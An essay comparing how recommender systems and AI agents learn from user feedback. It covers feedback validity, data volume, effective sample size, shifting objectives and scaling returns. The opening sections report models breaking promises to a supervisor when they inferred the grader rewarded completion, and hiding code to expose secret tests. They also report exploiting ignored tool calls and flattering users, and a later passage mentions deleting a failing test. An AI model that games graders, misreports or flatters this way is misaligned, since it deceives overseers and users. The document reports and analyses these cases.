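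Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

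The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways, and the graders in that run were not customers. If training on customers' approval has a similar effect, an agent could learn to work carefully only where the customer will look and to make the rest seem convincing. A conventional recommender can also exploit errors in its reward, for example by promoting clickbait, but it doesn't reason about who is scoring it, so it can't apply the strategy to a new kind of task.

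### Tests, audits, late results and complaints

Where a program can test the result, operators do not have to rely on approval alone, and a customer's politeness matters much less. But tests cover only part of what people want, and models exploit the gaps, as Composer did when it made broken tool calls that its training ignored. Højmark and colleagues cite a more elaborate case from the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

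Occasional audits can correct errors in easily collected feedback. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judging model the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. But these were school mathematics problems with known answers, and an agent's work may need an expert to check it. If an agent does a million tasks and each check takes 25 minutes, auditing 1% of them takes about 4,200 hours. Audits matter most when an operator compares closely matched agents, as successive versions of one company's agent will often be. Bodhwani and colleagues found that a language-model judge with access to the agents' actions ranked 25 agents almost perfectly overall, but preferred the worse of two closely matched agents 31% of the time.

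Later outcomes are often more reliable than immediate reactions. For example, a shopper may respond politely but give up without buying anything. Kongsilp suggests learning from what customers do afterwards, such as returning an item, cancelling a booking or repeating a request. But the operator has to wait for this evidence, and some failures never surface. A customer who pays slightly too much tax because of an agent's mistake may never find out.

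Users also complain when a system exploits their approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they objected to the new GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions within two days of completing the release. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice problems that language-model judges miss. But users can complain only about problems they can see. The flattery was visible on the screen, whereas τ²-bench's customers had no idea that anything had gone wrong.

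### Agent tasks with feedback as good as a recommender's

User feedback on an agent is as valid as feedback on a recommender only if the user sees the result and can tell whether it is good.

| Agent's task | What the user sees | Validity compared with a recommender's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest the next line of code | the whole suggestion | similar |
| Fix a bug that good tests cover | test results and the working program | better, for whatever the tests cover |
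| Draft a routine email | the whole draft | similar, and better if the user edits it before sending |
| Change a booking | the agent's message | worse, unless the company checks its records |
| Research an unfamiliar subject | a report the user can't easily judge | worse |
| Advise on a personal quarrel | advice the user may like because it is flattering | worse |

In programming, it is therefore relatively easy to get valid feedback, as it is to run trials safely. Valid feedback is much harder to get in research and professional advice, because people often ask for help with things they can't judge themselves. Their ratings may reflect how confident the agent sounded more than whether it was right, so operators will need experts or later results to check its work.

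Booking changes and similar office tasks lie in between. Unlike the customer, the company can see the database, but it has difficulty knowing what the records should contain. τ²-bench defines the correct result for every task in advance, and a company would have to do the same for each request it wanted to check. An easier step is to show customers the changed booking before asking for a rating, much as Li and colleagues had simulated users rate an agent again after seeing what it had changed on the site. Customers could then report a wrong date or a missing refund. They would still have little reason to report a refund that broke the airline's rules in their favour, so the company would have to check for those itself.

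## How many events there are, and how alike they are

One valid verdict on one task improves a system very little. An operator needs many verdicts, and each has to apply to tasks the system hasn't attempted yet.

### Counting events

YouTube (2026) reports that Shorts, its feed of short videos, averages 200 billion views a day. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). The number is probably higher now, since ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users then, and in July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Google's Gemini app had also reached a billion users by October (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

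Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives a customer's car while the customer stays ready to take over. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026), FSD had driven more than 10 billion miles by 4 May 2026, and its daily total had risen from 14 million miles at the start of the year to about 29 million in late April. A Tesla investor later put the rate at 13.7 billion miles a year, or about 38 million a day, as reported in Jin's *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают* (2026).

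Fully driverless miles are much scarcer. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. By the end of that month they had driven more than 220 million miles in total (Waymo, 2026), a distance Tesla's supervised fleet now covers in about six days. Dow (2026) reported in early September that Tesla's own robotaxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles, and in December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that the 10 million may include supervised driving, so the two figures may not be comparable.

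| System | Event | Approximate number per day | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts | video view | 200 billion | January 2026 |
| ChatGPT | message | 2.5 billion | mid-2025 |
| Cursor Tab | request for a completion | 400 million | September 2025 |
| Tesla FSD, supervised | mile | 38 million | July 2026 |
| Waymo, driverless | mile | 570,000 | March 2026 |
| Waymo, driverless | trip | 40,000 | 2025 |

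The trips come from Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025), which counts over 14 million for the year.

The choice of event can change these numbers enormously. If a car logs its surroundings ten times a second and averages 30 miles an hour, 38 million miles contain about 46 billion logged moments, which is getting close to the scale of Shorts. By Tesla's own figure of one major collision every 5.3 million miles, the same driving contains about seven major collisions. (Experts quoted in the Chinese report dispute how Tesla counts collisions.)

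Agent tasks are missing from the table because companies mostly publish other figures about agents, such as users and running time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The average OpenAI researcher runs agents for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Neither figure gives the number of tasks or how many succeeded.

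### Are agents short of data?

ChatGPT's messages suggest that agents can have enough events to learn from. Fewer than 30% of the messages were about work, and 56% of those asked the model to perform a task. That is up to 420 million requests a day, about 10,000 times the number of Waymo trips. Most of these were probably requests for a piece of writing, which a chatbot can answer in one reply, but they show that people bring plenty of work to language models.

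Tasks whose outcome the operator knows are scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about one message in 1,000. At that rate, 420 million requests a day would produce 420,000 reactions, and a reaction is often a poor guide to whether the task succeeded. Expert judgements are better, but at 25 minutes each, 420,000 would take 175,000 hours.

Even a company that studies its own staff's tasks can have trouble judging the outcomes. OpenAI's researchers are experts who know what they asked for, yet The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had also needed human help, so the operator has to work out how much of the success to credit to the agent.

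Growth in use won't necessarily close the gap, because tasks are getting longer. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between early and mid-2026. If one eight-hour job replaces 16 half-hour jobs, the agent does the same amount of work but the operator gets one verdict instead of 16.

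### Pooling a million tasks

Pooling means using records from different people or tasks as evidence about the same question. It suits recommenders well because a million views all help predict whether a certain kind of viewer will watch a certain kind of video, and the model represents every viewer and video with the same sort of numbers. One person's reaction to a new noodle recipe therefore improves predictions for other people who watch cooking clips.

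A million agent tasks might include 50,000 bug fixes, 10,000 contract reviews and a single request to sort out a yacht club's accounts. Each kind of work has its own standard of success. If the tasks fell evenly into 5,000 kinds, the operator would have 200 of each. That is too few to detect even a habit that raises success from 50% to 60%, which takes about 770 attempts.

Tasks from the same customer also partly repeat one another. An agent that struggles with one company's badly labelled spreadsheets will struggle with them again the next day, so the second failure adds less information than the first. Effective sample size, which earlier measured how much old logs lose when a model changes, can measure this loss too. For *n* tasks in groups of size *m*, it is

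*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks in the same group. The formula comes from adding up variances. If each outcome has variance σ², the sum of *m* independent outcomes has variance *m*σ². Correlation adds *r*σ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs in the group, which multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each supply 1,000 tasks, and *r* is 0.1. If the agent succeeds at half of all tasks, an organisation's success rate typically differs from the average by about 16 percentage points. The denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the million tasks estimate general quantities, such as the agent's average success rate across all organisations, about as precisely as 9,900 independent tasks would.

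| Organisations | Tasks from each | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 91,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92,000 | 503,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

More tasks from the same customers soon add little. If the 1,000 organisations supplied ten million tasks instead of one million, the effective number would rise only from about 9,910 to 9,990. It cannot exceed the number of organisations divided by *r*, which is 10,000 here. An operator whose estimates stopped improving might conclude that it had learned all it could from use, even though tasks from new customers could still improve them.

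Recommenders lose information in the same way, but they have so many events that plenty remains. If each viewer supplies 100 of the 200 billion daily views and *r* is 0.1, the views still carry as much information as 18 billion independent ones. Driving lies somewhere in between. *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026) reports 1.74 million cars with active FSD, including those whose owners bought it outright. They would average roughly 8,000 miles a year each, and many of those miles must be the same trip to work. Waymo's analysis of 220 million miles covers five areas. Waymo would probably learn more about how its cars would do in a new city from a modest number of miles somewhere different than from many more in those five.

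### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that all groups have the same size and the same internal correlation, and that they are independent of each other. Real organisations are not fully independent, because thousands of them use the same accounting software and would run into the same faults, so the true effective number could be lower than the formula gives.

The effective number can also be much higher when the question is how two versions of an agent compare. If an operator randomly assigns tasks within every organisation to the two versions, each organisation's usual difficulty affects both equally and cancels out. As long as the new version helps every organisation by the same amount, the effective number is *n*/(1 − *r*), or 1.1 million in the example. Comparing versions on live traffic can therefore be precise even when the tasks are heavily grouped. If the new version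 helps some organisations and harms others, the number of organisations matters again.

More importantly for learning, the formula does not measure transfer, which is how much practice at one task improves performance at another. Two tasks from one company may fail together only because the company's files are disorganized, even though one needs legal knowledge and the other arithmetic. Tasks from different companies may need the same skill even if their outcomes are unrelated. Effective sample size indicates how precise an average is, and an operator can know an agent's average success rate precisely without knowing how to raise it.

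### Variety within one job

Work differs a great deal even within one profession at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

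If an operator had equal numbers of both kinds of task, the average of 52% would not describe either kind. The outcomes of two tasks of the same kind would have a correlation of 0.29, nearly three times the value in the example with organisations. If kinds of work generally differed this much, a million tasks spread evenly over 1,000 kinds would provide about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because these two figures are unusually far apart and most kinds of work would fall between them.

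Variety among tasks also makes improvement hard to measure. If monitoring grew from 50% to 60% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 52% to 57% even if the agents had learned nothing. OpenAI warns of this problem in its own results. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Better agents probably account for much of the rise, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over.

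People also find new kinds of work for a model as they get used to it. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT's users send about 50% more messages a day and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). The average user therefore sends about a quarter fewer messages per kind of work. The total for each kind may still grow across all users, because a use that is new to one person is often already familiar to others. Whether the operator benefits from that growth depends on its ability to pool messages from different users.

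### Unwritten knowledge and private data

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that operators can pool much of this experience, partly because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. A model can't learn it by reading, so it has to learn it by doing the work. Many organisations, or at least many sectors, could then be learning at once without benefiting much from one another.

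Narayanan and Kapoor use electric power as a historical parallel. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners reorganised their buildings and staff around production lines. Each industry had to find out by experiment how to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that recommenders still depend on custom software, which can run to around a million lines of code, even though models have become more general. So recommenders improved partly through engineering for one specific product.

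Privacy is their other obstacle, and the law may enforce it in fields such as health care. Tacit knowledge may make one hospital's lesson useless in another, but privacy can block even a lesson that would have been useful in both.

Privacy limits learning especially severely because it reduces the number of organisations that share data. If nine in ten of the 1,000 organisations refused to share, the remaining 100 would supply 100,000 tasks, equivalent to about 990 independent ones at *r* = 0.1. Collecting ten times as many tasks from each would raise that only to about 1,000. The organisations that refuse are also likely to be alike. If hospitals, banks and law firms all withhold their records, the operator may learn a great deal about software companies but almost nothing about medicine.

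An operator can reduce the problem by combining general and local evidence. The best simple estimate of an agent's success rate at one organisation is a weighted average of its rate there and its rate everywhere. The weight on the local rate, after *m* tasks, is

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *r*)/*r*)

At *r* = 0.1, the last term is 9, so nine local tasks count as much as all the general evidence. If the agent has succeeded at three of nine tasks at a new customer and at 60% of tasks elsewhere, the estimate is about 47%. Pooling helps most in the first few days, and local experience soon outweighs the general evidence. Learning an organisation's unwritten rules would take far more than nine tasks, because there are many rules and each task reveals few of them. But the agent could learn them inside the organisation, in notes or in a small set of added weights that the developer never sees.

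### What one copy learns, every copy can have

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that copies of a model can share what they learn in a way that people cannot. An accountant who discovers a better way to check invoices can teach a few colleagues, but when an operator trains such a discovery into a model's weights, every customer's copy has it after the next release. On this view, it hardly matters that each organisation supplies only a thousand tasks, because the same model works in all the organisations.

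How much the variety of tasks matters depends on transfer, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task and the operator has 1,000 judged examples of each. If 20 examples of other kinds teach the model as much about contract reviews as one more contract review would, the other 999,000 examples are worth about 50,000 contract reviews, and variety is only a minor problem. If it takes 1,000 examples of other kinds to replace one contract review, they are worth only about 1,000. Both figures assume that lessons add up without repeating or damaging one another, so the real benefit would be smaller.

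Some evidence suggests that transfer within a field can be large. Composer 2, which Cursor trained mostly in simulated sessions, did far better than its base model on tasks from Cursor's own engineers. The growing use of Codex may be a sign of transfer beyond a field. OpenAI originally designed it for software development, but Johnston and colleagues found that its use was growing fastest among people who aren't software developers. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. This increase shows that these employees find the tools worth using, but not how well the agents do legal work or how much of their ability came from training on code.

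Even with true outcomes as feedback, Kongsilp's customer-service model got better at airline tasks but worse overall. Airline bookings and retail orders are very similar kinds of office work, but learning one seems to have made the model worse at the other. A larger model with a better balance of tasks might not have this problem. By contrast, the evaluation group METR measured Anthropic's recent progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though The Rundown AI cautions that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

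Shared weights also spread mistakes. A single update in April 2025 made ChatGPT more flattering to users everywhere, whereas an accountant's bad habit harms only their employer.

The two sides may be right about different kinds of knowledge. Running the tests before editing code is a good habit almost anywhere, so an operator can learn its value from a thousand companies and give it to every copy of the agent. A rule that one company's finance director must approve any invoice over $5,000 is useless elsewhere, and training it into shared weights could do harm. Some organisations already write such knowledge down for their agents. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which let people share instructions for complex workflows. An agent can follow a rule that is written down, and so no longer tacit, without learning it from a thousand tasks.

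## Whether the objective stays fixed

A lesson from one task helps with another only if both tasks count the same things as success. What a recommender learned about clicks loses much of its value once the company decides that clicks no longer matter. People who compare recommenders with agents often describe the recommender's objective as stable, but "stable" can mean several things:

- The objective is fixed over time, so last year's data still measures what the operator wants.
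- All users share it, so one user's result is evidence about how to serve another.
- Someone can write it down in advance, so a program can compute the reward without asking anyone.

An objective can have some of these properties without the others. A video company may always have wanted satisfied viewers, but nobody can write satisfaction down as a formula. The company can easily write a formula that counts clicks, but it may replace that formula next year.

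| | Fixed over time | Shared by all users | Written down in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender's metric | between redesigns | mostly | yes |
| Safe, legal arrival by car | yes | yes | mostly |
| Preferred driving style | no | no | partly |
| Request to an agent | sometimes not even for one task | no | partly |

### Clicks, watch time and satisfaction at YouTube

YouTube has changed its metric more than once. It ranked videos by popularity in 2008 and later chose recommendations by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that time watched would become the leading measure, because thumbnails and titles can mislead. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's later account of its recommender, so the new recommender did worse by the old metric.

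Some creators then shortened their videos so that people would finish them, while others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire, because it rewarded videos that led to longer viewing sessions overall.

Viewers can regret what they watch, so YouTube later began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, said the aim was long-term value to the user. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that he added that the weight of each signal differs between people, and even for the same person at different times. For example, time spent may count for more on a television,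 and a "like" for more on a phone. Even a recommender's objective is therefore not quite the same for all users.

Some old data stays useful after a metric changes. If a company recorded how long people watched, it can go back and score a click followed by ten seconds of viewing as a failure. But if the new metric relies on survey answers, the company can't apply it to data from before it asked those questions.

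Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the arrangement at YouTube as two nested problems. Let Φ stand for the system's set-up, including the definition of the reward. Training finds the model weights that best fit that reward, θ*(Φ). The engineers then look for the set-up whose trained model does best on the business measures *M* that the company really cares about:

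Φ* = the Φ that maximises *M*(θ*(Φ))

The reward is constant inside the training problem but can change in the outer problem. The prediction errors of models trained on different rewards are not comparable, because predicting only clicks is easier than predicting clicks and satisfaction. The engineers have to compare such models on a common measure and ultimately test them with real viewers.

People traditionally solved the outer problem by hand. Wang and colleagues gave much of it to agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent proposed a new reward that accounted for whether a viewer was actively engaged, and using this reward raised the main measure for that part of YouTube by 0.17%. People still chose the measures and reviewed the results.

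### Facebook's points

Facebook's 2018 change of metric shows how much such a choice can depend on company politics. That January Mark Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content (Fortune (2018)). The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz (2021)) draws on internal documents that contain the points system behind the phrase. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other.

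Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes and one significant comment scores 230, while an inflammatory post with 40 likes and ten significant comments scores 340. The post therefore scores higher under the new system, even though the photo would score far higher on likes alone.

Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being. According to the documents, the company also had a commercial reason, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Commercially, the change partly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

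Facebook's data scientists warned that publishers and political parties were moving toward outrage because it earned comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Still, the example shows how a formula can stay the same while what it measures changes. A comment in 2019 may have earned as many points as one in early 2018, but it was more likely to be part of a quarrel.

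Facebook's staff proposed to stop favouring posts that the system predicted would draw shares and comments down a long chain of reshares. The company did this for civic and health topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it substantially reduced the interactions that the 2018 formula counted. Inverse's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a like* reports that Facebook also eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each.

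So recommenders have stable objectives between redesigns, which is still an advantage. If a metric lasts three years and the operator updates the model daily, more than 1,000 successive updates optimize for it.

### Recommendations that change what people want

A recommender can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Suppose a viewer engages with 30% of local-history clips and 25% of football clips, but would engage with 50% of football clips after watching ten of them. A recommender that considers only the next clip will choose history and get about 30 engagements from 100 clips. One that plans ahead will choose football and get about 47.5, with 2.5 from the first ten clips and 45 from the other 90. The higher engagement doesn't show whether the viewer is glad to have become more interested in football.

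Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that planning for long-term engagement gives a recommender an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. They propose comparing the preferences people develop under a recommender with those they would develop under random recommendations. In their simulation, a planning recommender did 35% worse than a short-sighted one on a measure based on this comparison, and the short-sighted one did 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. Their simulated users followed an assumed model of how tastes change, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs on real platforms.

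Some evidence comes from real users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Those who were moved also became more conservative on several current issues, though their party allegiance didn't measurably change. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably in part because they kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Political opinions differ from tastes in videos, but the experiment shows that a feed can lastingly change what people choose to see.

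Changing someone's preferences isn't always harmful. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people often consent to it, as when someone wants to learn to enjoy jazz. To tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, a recommender would need to know which preferences the person wants to have, and clicks don't reveal that. An agent could also change a user's preferences, for instance if the user came to prefer the style of report it usually writes.

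### What stays the same in driving

The core of a self-driving car's objective hardly changes. The car should reach its destination, obey the law and not crash, and nearly everyone on the road agrees on this. Most of what varies is the situation. When winter storms knocked out traffic lights at major San Francisco intersections (Waymo, 2023), Waymo's cars had to drive differently to meet the same objective. A turn on a red light may be legal in one city and illegal in the next, but "obey the local law" covers both if the car knows where it is.

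Driving style is less settled. Each driver can choose a style, but only from those Tesla defines. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five profiles, from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, which drives fast and changes lanes often. Drivers used to set their own margin above the limit, and Electrek (2026) complains that Tesla replaced that setting with the fixed profiles.

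Companies revise the style of driverless cars too. Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). A Waymo manager explained in the article, as quoted by Human Progress, that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A recording of a car waiting patiently behind a double-parked van might have been a good example before this change and a bad one after it. A recording of a near miss shows something to avoid in both periods, so the data most relevant to safety keeps its value best.

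### A new objective with every request

An agent's objective can change with every request. One customer wants a contract shortened, and the next wants every clause kept and explained. Requests are also often incomplete. A programmer who asks an agent to make a failing test pass wants the program to work, but the agent could do what was literally asked by deleting the test. A viewer scrolling through videos makes no request, so the recommender system doesn't have to work out what a request left unsaid.

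Users also change their requests during a task. Suppose someone asks for a Friday flight to Lisbon, then writes after 20 steps that the meeting has moved to Monday. If the agent takes another 20 steps and books the wrong flight, a training method that penalises all 40 steps equally will penalise a good search for Friday flights. The operator can reduce this problem by recording which request applied at each step and judging each part of the work against that request. But a "thanks" or "that's wrong" at the end rarely shows which part the user is judging.

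In reinforcement learning notation, a recommender's reward is a function *r*(*s*, *a*) of the situation and the action. An agent's reward can be written *r*(*s*, *a*, *g*), where *g* is the user's current request. Written this way, the agent's objective is also fixed, since it is always to do what the user asked. But someone has to work out the value of *r* for each new *g*. Facebook could score every post with one formula, whereas a shortened contract and a flight booking need different checks.

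An operator can avoid this work by rewarding user approval for every kind of request. This restores a single fixed objective, but for many tasks, users can't judge the results.

### Lyft and the case for continual learning

A changing objective is only one of the reasons a system may need to keep learning. Behdin and colleagues list four ways in which the world can change after deployment:

- The system's own actions change it, as when recommendations alter a viewer's tastes.
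- Outside conditions change, such as the seasons, the market or the wear on a machine.
- People change the goals, for example because of a new regulation.
- Situations turn up that the system never met in training.

They argue that a system facing such changes should never stop learning if it meets the conditions of what they call measurable deployment. The task must be too complex for the system to master with the resources it has, and a trustworthy reward signal must remain available. A program that has completely solved checkers fails the first condition. A robot vacuum cleaner may fail the second when it moves from a factory full of measuring equipment to a home where it gets only occasional feedback.

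Their most detailed commercial success is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that Lyft used to match drivers and riders without properly considering where each trip would leave the driver. The new system estimates *V*, the amount an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. Leaving out cancellations and the discount for later earnings, the value of a trip is

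fare + *V*(destination) − *V*(current location)

Suppose *V* is $225 in Oakland at 7 a.m. and $200 in San Francisco when the driver would arrive. A $45 trip from Oakland to San Francisco is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20. A $30 trip to a suburb where *V* is $180 is worth −$15. After each trip, the system moves its estimate for the starting point toward the fare plus *V* at the destination. With a learning rate of 0.1, the $45 trip would raise Oakland's *V* from $225 to $227. When drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, the estimates there rose above the previous week's and later came back down.

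Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off for everyone in a region, in alternating blocks of time, for a month. It couldn't give the system to only half its users, because both halves would share the same drivers. While the system was on, Lyft failed to find a driver for 13% fewer requests, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Lyft estimated internally that the change added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

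Behdin and colleagues attribute the gain to the system's ability to keep adapting. But the test compared the system with a method that didn't plan ahead, so part of the gain may have come from planning. A comparison with a planning system that Lyft retrained once a week would have separated the two effects.

The market around Lyft changed constantly, but the reward was always the driver's earnings in dollars, or zero while the driver waited. Behdin and colleagues don't rate changing goals as the main challenge in any of their three cases (Lyft, Cursor's Tab and robots trained in simulation). Lyft is therefore good evidence that a system can learn continually in a changing world, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the goal also changes.

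Open-ended agent work easily meets the condition that the task be too complex to master. It meets the condition about reward only where tests, experts or users can reliably judge the result. Behdin and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't support continual learning from customers' thanks for work they can't evaluate, such as some research reports.

### Changing the goal with a sentence

The best defence of agents is that they can take on a new objective without retraining. A user can tell an agent to favour short answers, or to ignore cost and finish by noon, and it will usually try. A model trained to predict clicks has no input for such an instruction.

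Recommenders are a little more flexible than this contrast suggests. Many predict several reactions separately and combine them in a formula, so the operator can change the weights overnight. A goal that the old signals don't capture takes more work. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook added viewers' "true interest" to its video ranking. Facebook had to survey viewers every day and train a small additional model on their answers. The new model identified true interests with 63.2% precision, compared with 48.3% for the earlier rules. An agent can start on such a goal as soon as someone describes it.

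YouTube's experiment lets us compare both kinds of system in one company. Wang and colleagues set their agents' goals in a prompt that listed the measures to improve in order of importance. When the team moved the agents to another part of YouTube, with different data and a different ranking model, the agents produced useful proposals within a few rounds. One proposal raised the main measure there by 1.10%. The ranking models, by contrast, needed hours of training for each new configuration.

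But knowing the goal was not enough for the agents to reach it well. In a separate test, the team asked agents to improve the ranking model's training method and varied what the prompt contained. With a full record of earlier attempts and their results, the agents' average score was −0.84 on a standardised scale where lower is better. Without the record it was 1.05, the worst of the versions tested. Each average covers only six runs, but the intervals around the two don't overlap.

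The agents used this experience as text in the prompt, so their weights did not have to change. YouTube could fit about a hundred past attempts into each prompt because it stored only what each attempt had changed. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a limited prompt can support learning over a long deployment, where an agent has to work out which of many earlier actions mattered and keep trying new ones.

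## Returns and plateaus in recommender systems

A recommender's operator can measure how much the system improves with more data, as long as the metric stays the same. Engineers have published such measurements since at least 2014. Some found steady gains and others found a plateau, mostly because they measured different things and added different kinds of data.

### Power laws and plateaus

When returns follow a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. Suppose every tenfold increase in data cuts a model's error by 10%. Going from 1 million to 10 million examples takes 9 million more examples, while the same 10% cut takes 900 million more when going from 100 million to 1 billion. Each extra example helps less than the one before, but adding data keeps reducing the error. The curve soon looks flat on a chart with ordinary axes, but it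 is a straight line on a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten.

Real systems also have a floor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will click. Kuaishou's *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) fitted this formula to a recommender built on a language model:

loss = 0.4232 + 502.32/*N*^0.3325 + 7.02/*D*^0.1865

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The first term is the floor, the second is the error from limited model size, and the third is the error from limited data. For a model with 8 billion weights, the formula gives:

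| Training tokens | Error from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.147 | 0.826 |
| 10 billion | 0.096 | 0.775 |
| 100 billion | 0.062 | 0.741 |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 0.041 | 0.720 |

Each tenfold increase in data removes 35% of the error caused by limited data, but the total loss falls by only 6%, then 4%, then 3%. This model's loss can't go below 0.68, however much data it gets. A larger model's loss could, so the level at which loss plateaus as data grows depends partly on the model's size. Kuaishou cautions that it ran few experiments and that its models started from an existing language model, whose abilities the formula doesn't fully separate out.

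### Loss, ranking and business results

Prediction loss measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from what people actually did. Ranking measures depend only on whether the model puts the right items first. Live tests measure business results, such as clicks and sales. The same improvement can look tiny on one of these measures and large on another.

In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) describe a new model for an advertising system that handles about 100,000 requests a second. They measured its normalized entropy, which is its loss divided by the loss of a model that always predicts the average click rate. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The new model scored 0.7146, which is 0.81% lower than the old model's 0.7204. In a week-long live test, it increased clicks by 2.96% and the value of sales to advertisers by 4.65%.

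The gain shows that small improvements on a nearly flat loss curve can still matter to a business, though it doesn't measure the return to data because it came from a new design. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that a 0.1% reduction in loss usually raises a large platform's main measures by more than 0.5%, an even higher ratio. One likely reason is that many items compete for each place on the screen, so slightly better predictions can change which item is shown.

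### Early results from Facebook and ByteDance

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan et al., 2014) studied a system that served over 750 million daily users. Training on a random 10% of the data made normalized entropy only about 1% worse than training on all of it. Retraining every day instead of every week improved normalized entropy by about 1%, about the same gain as from using ten times as much data.

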